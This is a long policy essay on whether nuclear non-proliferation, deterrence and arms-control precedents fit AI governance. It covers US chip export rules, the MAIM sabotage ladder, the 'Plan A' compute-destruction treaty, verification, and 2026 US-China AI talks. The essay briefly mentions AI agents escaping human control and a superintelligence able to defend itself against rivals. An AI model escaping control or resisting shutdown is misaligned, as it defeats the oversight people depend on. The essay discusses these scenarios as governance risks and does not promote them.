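Supporters of an AI agency want its inspectors to count chips because chips are the part of AI most like uranium. Even without such an agency, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers see these restrictions as the beginnings of a non-proliferation system that would keep the most dangerous AI models from spreading, as nuclear controls have slowed the spread of the bomb.

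### The case for controlling chips

A detailed version of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, whose 19 authors worked at universities, research institutes and OpenAI. A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power (often called "compute") to build an AI model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, with four properties that should make them easier to control:

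- Large training projects are hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
- A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas it's much harder to stop a file from spreading.
- Regulators can count chips and measure how much work they do.
- Very few companies can make the best ones.

Nuclear fuel makers mine uranium ore and then enrich it, to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Similarly, chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that are below or above some dangerous level of ability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Chips may even be easier to control, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts items that have both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of those has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

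Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable AI model has many, so chip controls obstruct far more harmless activity. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. Strictly speaking, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, rather than to the uranium itself. The difference matters because a bomb uses up its uranium, while the same chips can train one model after another.

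The difference that most weakens the analogy is that a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb design, is ready to use. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so chip controls are much less effective once a model has leaked.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison can still be useful despite differences like these. It can give people a vocabulary, draw attention to past failures and make ambitious policies thinkable. This is a good defence of the research, but it is less help to an official writing an export rule, because the rule has to work on actual chips.

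### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, turned the comparison into a plan for an alliance in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title recalls Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits (especially with poorer countries), and stopping non-members from undercutting the agreement. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and large data centres.

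The allies' control of the supply chain makes this threat credible. O'Keefe estimates that the allies contribute more than 90% of the chain's value. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can produce.

O'Keefe makes many of the same concessions as Sastry and colleagues and adds some political ones. The plan works best if private companies develop the AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that wants advanced AI for its own security may regulate its national champions, or itself, leniently.

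The plan also differs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in who agrees to it. According to RAND's Boudreaux, whom Hatz cites, the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. American chip controls are aimed at China, the other leading AI power, which has not agreed to them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

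In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued worldwide chip controls. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Mostly without a licence, if buyers certified that they would follow the rules |
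| Most other countries | India, Poland, Brazil | Limited by caps |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran, North Korea | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The rule measured the caps in "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle tier could have chips with a combined score of 790 million through the end of 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave security assurances could get up to double that. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count toward the cap.

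Companies that passed a security review had a much higher limit in each country, which started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027. American cloud companies with the broadest form of approval had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier.

The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the weights were published or the model was less capable than the best one with published weights. A company in Beijing could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing the weights of a more capable model.

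The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Chip companies and some American allies had protested against the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

### How much officials borrowed from non-proliferation

The Diffusion Rule looks a bit like the nuclear system, with trusted suppliers, conditions for most other countries and a short list of excluded ones. It also mentions "proliferation" and the risk that AI could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. But its explanation of the policy doesn't compare chips with uranium or cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. It relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the need to preserve the United States' technological lead.

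The rule also differed from the nuclear precedent in its details. Its licences, country groups and approved customers were already standard parts of American export law. O'Keefe himself thought Chips for Peace might at first look like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The rule had no international inspectors and no promise by the leading powers to limit themselves. Of O'Keefe's three commitments, it included most of the one on non-members and part of the one on sharing benefits, but it set no safety rules for American developers.

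The caps are the clearest evidence that the chip controls had a different aim from nuclear ones. Officials set the limits for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind what they thought the most advanced models would need. Nuclear treaties are meant to stop more countries from ever getting the bomb, but the caps were meant to control when other countries reached a given level of AI. That makes sense for a technology that everyone will eventually have.

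The rule overlaps with work by researchers like Sastry and colleagues, who also discuss training thresholds and the security of model weights. They may well have influenced the rule, but officials could have taken their ideas without believing that a chip is like uranium.

### The chip rules in late 2026

The Trump administration has loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China. They now decide case by case, subject to conditions. The H200 is more capable than the H100, so this change is hard to reconcile with the uranium comparison. It looks more like ordinary trade policy, in which a government weighs lost sales against security.

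A stricter rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with a loophole with no close nuclear equivalent. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, without any chips entering China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, across one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

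The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Finally, the new rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

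The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) officially explains the rule as closing gaps in existing controls, without mentioning nuclear weapons. It blames Chinese companies that get round the rules and middlemen who let them. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must check who owns their customers.

Some evidence suggests that the gaps were large. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly a million H100s. The estimate is second-hand and smuggling is hard to measure, but even a tenth of that number would be twice what the Diffusion Rule allowed a typical country by 2027.

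### Why a limit on computing power goes out of date

The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity". Critics say a skilled designer could build a bomb with less, but the amount depends on the physics of a chain reaction, which hasn't changed since 1945.

AI laws use a different kind of number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Diffusion Rule used 10²⁶. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate has continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in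 January 2025 would take

10²⁶ × (½)^(*t*/8)

operations *t* months later.

Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The same idea can apply to a data centre with 760 H100s, just below the November 2026 threshold. Each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run, for a total of about 3 × 10¹⁷.

| Date | Operations needed for the same ability | Training time on 760 H100s | Uranium-235 in one significant quantity |
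|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10.4 years | 25 kg |
| January 2026 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 years | 25 kg |
| January 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 16 months | 25 kg |
| January 2028 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 5 to 6 months | 25 kg |

With no added chips, the data centre goes from needing a decade to needing half a year. By about March 2027, the ability would also fall below the European threshold. These dates are very uncertain. Epoch estimated a halving time of 5 to 14 months, which would put the 2028 figure between about four weeks and 21 months. New methods may also help small clusters less than large ones.

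Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year for this reason, but a regulator also has to know which way to move them. A threshold meant to stop people from getting a particular dangerous ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, has to keep falling until it eventually covers computers that ordinary businesses own. A threshold meant to maintain a lead over China can rise as the most advanced models grow. The Diffusion Rule's limits for approved companies rose eightfold in about two years, so the rule was clearly meant to protect a lead.

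### The case against the non-proliferation framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), defence policy researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons for thinking the whole comparison is a mistake. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as reliably as plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't.

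They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization or the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for widely available technologies.

Their point about inputs is broadly right, but it oversimplifies the nuclear case. Scarce uranium delayed the Soviet bomb by much less than General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected. Elsewhere, alliances and treaties did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

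One reply is that controls are useful even if they only cause delay. Sastry and colleagues say that limits on computing power may slow the spread of an ability without preventing it, and that society should use the extra time to prepare. Defenders could, for example, use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good. Horowitz and Kahn's own point that AI capability is a matter of degree supports this argument. A country that gets its first bomb five years late still has a bomb, but a country a year behind in AI may be at a disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts.

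Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls provide "a window of time", but they object to the hope of locking the technology down, and Sastry and colleagues mostly agree. The disagreement is over whether the delay is worth the drawbacks. Controls give China a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't need American technology, and once it has one, the United States loses its leverage. American companies and their partners also lose business because of the controls. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

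The answer also depends on what happens during the delay. Even a few months could be valuable if governments use them to strengthen their defences. But if developers keep racing, the controls will have preserved an American lead without making anyone much safer.

### The encryption comparison

Opponents of AI export controls can point to US controls on encryption, which the government later relaxed. In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition because intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Companies could generally export only programs with weak, 40-bit keys.

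The controls failed in several ways. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters published the program's source code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export and scan. The limit on key length also went out of date, much as a training threshold does. In 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. American companies complained that foreign competitors were selling stronger products, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

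In this comparison, the danger is that the United States will damage its own industry and restrict free speech without gaining anything. The remedy is to allow the software to be exported, and the officials who think export controls can stop mathematics from spreading are to blame.

The encryption precedent fits model weights very well, because they are files, developers abroad publish their own, and one leak is enough to defeat a control. It fits chips badly, because an H100 is hardware and can't be published the way code can. The November 2026 US rule made roughly the same distinction by dropping the control on weights and tightening the one on chips, though the published explanations don't show that anyone had encryption in mind.

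The spread of strong encryption also turned out fairly well, and the spread of advanced AI may not. Encryption made it harder for the police to read some messages, but it protected online banking and shopping for everyone else. A model that can break into computer systems or help design a pathogen could do much more harm in the wrong hands, and that danger remains even if the controls are leaky.

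## Nuclear deterrence and arms treaties as models for the United States and China

The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent, but it couldn't deal with the Soviet Union unilaterally once both had nuclear weapons. The two countries threatened each other with retaliation, and from 1963 they also signed treaties that limited nuclear tests and later missiles. Some people now want the United States and China to adopt AI versions of the threats, the treaties or both.

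### How nuclear deterrence works

To deter someone is to stop them from acting by making them expect to lose more than they gain. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after a surprise nuclear attack, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It depends on three conditions:

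- **Survivable retaliation.** Both countries kept some of their missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not hope to find and sink all at once.
- **Clear attribution.** Satellites and radar can show where a missile came from, so the victim knows whom to punish.
- **A visible red line.** Nobody could mistake a large nuclear attack for something else, or carry one out by degrees.

An uncertain threat of retaliation can still deter an attack. Suppose a state would gain *G* if it attacked and the other side did not retaliate, and lose *L* if the other side did, which it thinks will happen with probability *p*. On average the attack is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). In a nuclear war the loss is close to everything a country has. If that loss is a hundred times the gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack.

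### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a version of nuclear deterrence for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads AI at Meta.

Like Katzke and Futerman, the three men think that rival powers would have good reason to wreck a superintelligence project before it finished, whether they feared its success or a loss of control. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

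1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model weights, the training data or the chip factories, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles hit the data centre, although the paper considers this probably unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, as in any other great-power crisis.

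The trigger is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The clearest sign of one would be what the paper calls intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation quickly builds a better one. Rivals would have to act before this went far, because the resulting system might be able to defend itself.

In this account, both sides hold back because they expect to lose whatever they build. A large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect, and burying one would add years and enormous costs. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists and want governments to make it more stable. They recommend agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, and building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections would help spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers. They also cite as a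 parallel the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers gave up most missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

MAIM leads to nearly the opposite advice from the Manhattan Project comparison. Under MAIM, an American crash programme to build superintelligence would itself be the provocation, and whichever country sought a monopoly would be to blame.

### How sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation

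Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected within days, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), that MAIM isn't much like MAD. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it has been hit, but under MAIM a state attacks first to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Leaders in a crisis therefore have a reason to hurry, instead of the reason to wait that nuclear deterrence gives them.

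Attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons are probably a closer precedent, and their record is mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret nuclear programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

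Deterrence also depends on the size of the punishment. A state that loses a data centre loses money and time, but it survives. If the loss were a fifth of what the state hoped to gain from superintelligence, the formula above gives 1/(1 + 0.2), so rivals would need a better than 83% chance of catching and stopping the project. They could increase the punishment by threatening a wider war, but it is hard to know whether anyone would believe them.

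Attribution is also a problem, because covert sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck, but a threat can deter only someone who knows about it. A government could advertise its general readiness to sabotage without admitting to particular attacks, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. But then a company whose training run fails for ordinary reasons might suspect Beijing.

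Most critics focus on the red line. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that governments would struggle to see how far a rival had got and to know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed few extra chips, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the proposed ban on superintelligence research, thinks the line would have to come much earlier, while there was still time to respond. That would rule out much of the work AI companies want to do.

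Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defending deterrence as better than the alternatives. They think states can work out red lines in advance, with fully automated AI research as the obvious candidate. That line is clearer than "a bid for dominance", but crossing it would still be harder to detect than a missile launch. Companies already use AI for much of their programming and a growing share of their research, so the last human contribution may disappear gradually, with no change visible from outside the building.

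The commentary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* acknowledges that a superintelligence could give its owner complete power over other countries only if it undermined nuclear deterrence, which the commentary calls "a high bar". A government that trusted its nuclear-armed submarines to survive an attack would therefore have less reason to risk a war over another country's data centre.

So MAIM only partly meets the three conditions. It works fairly well as a warning that rivals may respond to a crash programme. The claim that it already keeps the peace is harder to support, since American companies have openly pursued superintelligence for years and China is not publicly known to have sabotaged any of their projects to stop them.

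### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures in 2026, proposes creating the missing conditions by treaty. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Under "Plan A", which they recommend rather than predict, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

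Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the deal is supposed to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides audit. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy the computing power the other had added since signing it. According to a summary of the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this could involve kill switches that the rival controls.

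This fits deterrence theory better than MAIM does. The treaty would define violations, auditors would look for them, and everyone would know who held the switch. But a state that planned to cheat would try to disable the switches first, so the other side would have to decide quickly whether a fault was an accident. The switches would also be a tempting target for hackers and a possible means of blackmail.

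Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, that if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had signed it. During the 2030s the world would have accumulated chips, along with published algorithms that the deal's members had judged too dangerous to use. Someone who thinks the present race is 99% likely to end in extinction has little to lose by risking this, but someone who puts the likelihood at 10% and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress manageable could lose a lot.

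Forethought recognises that compute destruction is meant to solve this problem, but it would solve only half of it, because people would still know the algorithms. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by running the banned techniques on chips left over from before the deal.

### Three inspections or seven

Plan A needs both governments to accept a great deal of checking. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how much checking it required. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from that dispute.

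Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. A visit could settle a doubtful case, but inspectors could also use it to spy. The two sides also still disagreed about procedures and wording, and the comprehensive ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that required inspectors. The Soviet Union tested underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

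Daley's point is that neither number came from science. Each was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government could live with. A made-up example shows why no technical answer existed. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random:

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that three inspections include one | Chance that seven inspections include one |
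|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better than this. Even so, a country could still have hidden a single test despite seven inspections, though three might have been enough to discourage a long series. A few inspections may be less effective for AI, because a country usually needs several tests to develop a new type of bomb and risks exposure each time, whereas one hidden training run might produce a dangerous model.

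Daley imagines a modest agreement to show what verification would involve. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both countries could keep developing AI but would get warning of each other's progress. A monitor would want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are used for. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which buildings are used for secret work, and how a leading company trains its models.

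Missile silos are comparatively easy to check because they are large, stay in one place and have one purpose. Biological weapons are much harder to verify, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but a single cluster of chips may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency.

He expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the treaty in the other country will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which will increase the fear of spying. Better AI may not help, because a system that is good at spotting violations will also be good at extracting secrets from the same data.

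The test-ban debate included a technical argument of this kind. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Opponents thought this possibility was reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret.

### Making AI treaties easier to verify

Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). After reviewing how inspectors and governments checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement, he concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators managed successfully. His argument concerns AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. For it to hold, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data. Governments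 would have to set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would require new, narrow-purpose devices in data centres. It would also need a special data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run calculations on sensitive records without revealing the records.

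Companies and researchers have built a few of the pieces. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software to indicate which country its chips were in. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks. None of this is a system that has been tested against a hostile intelligence service. Work on Baker's first condition is therefore partly under way, and work on the second has barely begun.

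The nuclear precedent for this kind of preparation is encouraging. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI equivalent would have to work in much shorter cycles, partly because better algorithms keep changing how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

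Verification also can't make a country want a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leading country has a strong reason to refuse limits. Daley accepts this, and thinks mutual warning is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last. Cold War treaties depended partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable and roughly equal, and AI may not offer the same basis for a treaty.

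### The case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson argued for an AI détente in 2026. Détente was the partial relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, most closely associated with Henry Kissinger, whose biography Ferguson is writing. Ferguson had already argued for a new détente with China in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. That essay treats détente as a way to conduct a cold war without letting it turn hot, in which rivals keep competing but negotiate over the dangers they share, rather than as friendship or appeasement. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison had called for American and Chinese talks on AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023).

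This precedent is attractive because it requires less than a ban. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers, and each used its own satellites to check that the other complied. They promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide the launchers, and neither had to admit inspectors. An AI equivalent might begin with large data centres, which satellites can also see.

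But the 1972 agreement limited launchers, not warheads, so both superpowers put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on chips would have a similar weakness if developers learned to do more with each one. The superpowers also had roughly comparable forces when they reached that agreement. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, puts China's AI computing capacity at between 1% and 4% of America's, which gives Beijing more reason than Washington to want limits.

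American critics of the original détente thought the Soviet Union had used it to gain an advantage. Ronald Reagan joked that détente was what a farmer has with his turkey until Thanksgiving. People who expect superintelligence within a few years could make the same complaint about an AI détente, since a small violation of an AI agreement might matter much more than an extra missile.

### What the two governments agreed in autumn 2026

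President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits that autumn, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk regularly and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit AI development.

| Summit | What they agreed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Binding rules, enforcement and verification |
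| Shenzhen, November | By American accounts, some minimum guardrails and human involvement in major military decisions | Details of the guardrails and a way to check compliance |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September announcements from both governments. The announcements are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where China's State Council writes "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

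Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the preparations, wanted a way to notify the other country when something went wrong. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the talks covered AI agents outside human control and terrorists or criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent put the responsibility on the companies. When an interviewer asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down."

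Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced the understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which he first applied it to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller category. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

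The rivalry continued during the talks. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, rather than arms control. Washington and Moscow adopted several such measures during the Cold War. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents that might look like an attack. The 1971 agreement is probably the closest nuclear parallel to an AI incident channel.

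The evidence that officials had these precedents in mind is thin. *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) used the word "hotline", and Mills reports that an unnamed American official compared the channel with the one to Moscow. The published wording on the channel contains no such comparison. Lonergan quotes Bessent's explanation that more openness would help "just like with any cross-border activity", which could describe banking or air traffic as easily as missiles.

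Lonergan finds an echo of nuclear diplomacy in China's statement that AI must stay under human control. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was about nuclear weapons themselves, so it isn't evidence that anyone was reasoning by analogy.

A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

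## AI developers compared with the atomic scientists

The comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer is about the people who build the technology, whereas comparisons with arms treaties and hotlines are about actions only governments can take. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and advised the government to use it on Japan. After the war he argued for international control and opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government took away his security clearance. People can therefore cite him as a guilty man or as an expert whom the government ignored, depending on whether they mean his work during the war or his advice after it.

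### Who has made the comparison

AI developers compared themselves with the atomic scientists before the public did. In a 2019 interview with Cade Metz of the *New York Times*, Sam Altman said OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition. He paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, used to answer questions about dangerous work with Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He had stopped saying this by May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers.

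While promoting his film *Oppenheimer*, released in July 2023, Christopher Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment" and asking what responsibilities they had. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark three years later in *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*. Altman complained that the film would not inspire children to become physicists.

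In August 2026 Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, compared AI engineers who warn about their own work with the Manhattan Project's scientists. Posner (2026) writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that those scientists foresaw the risks but "felt impotent" because they had no authority to impose limits.

### Szilárd's secrecy campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd had more influence than that, at least at first. In 1933, years before anyone had split a uranium atom, he worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, and he patented the idea in 1934. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Szilárd also suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should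 share dangerous results only with one another.

This became urgent after the discovery of fission in December 1938. If each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilárd nearly succeeded anyway. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked a journal to hold back the Columbia group's results. Other American laboratories and several prominent British physicists promised to cooperate.

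The plan also depended on Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which was doing the same experiments, and Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle. His team doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. The team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if somebody else published first. A bomb also seemed many years away, if it was possible at all.

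Joliot published, and the pact collapsed. Physicists did not censor themselves thoroughly until more than a year later, after the war had begun. They then withheld two important findings made in 1940: that carbon would work in a reactor, and that reactors could make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb.

In a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, the researcher Katja Grace assessed how much Szilárd had achieved. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), his forecasts were good but his actions had mixed results. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. The secrecy campaign was probably a good bet at the time for slowing the German project, but it may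 have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

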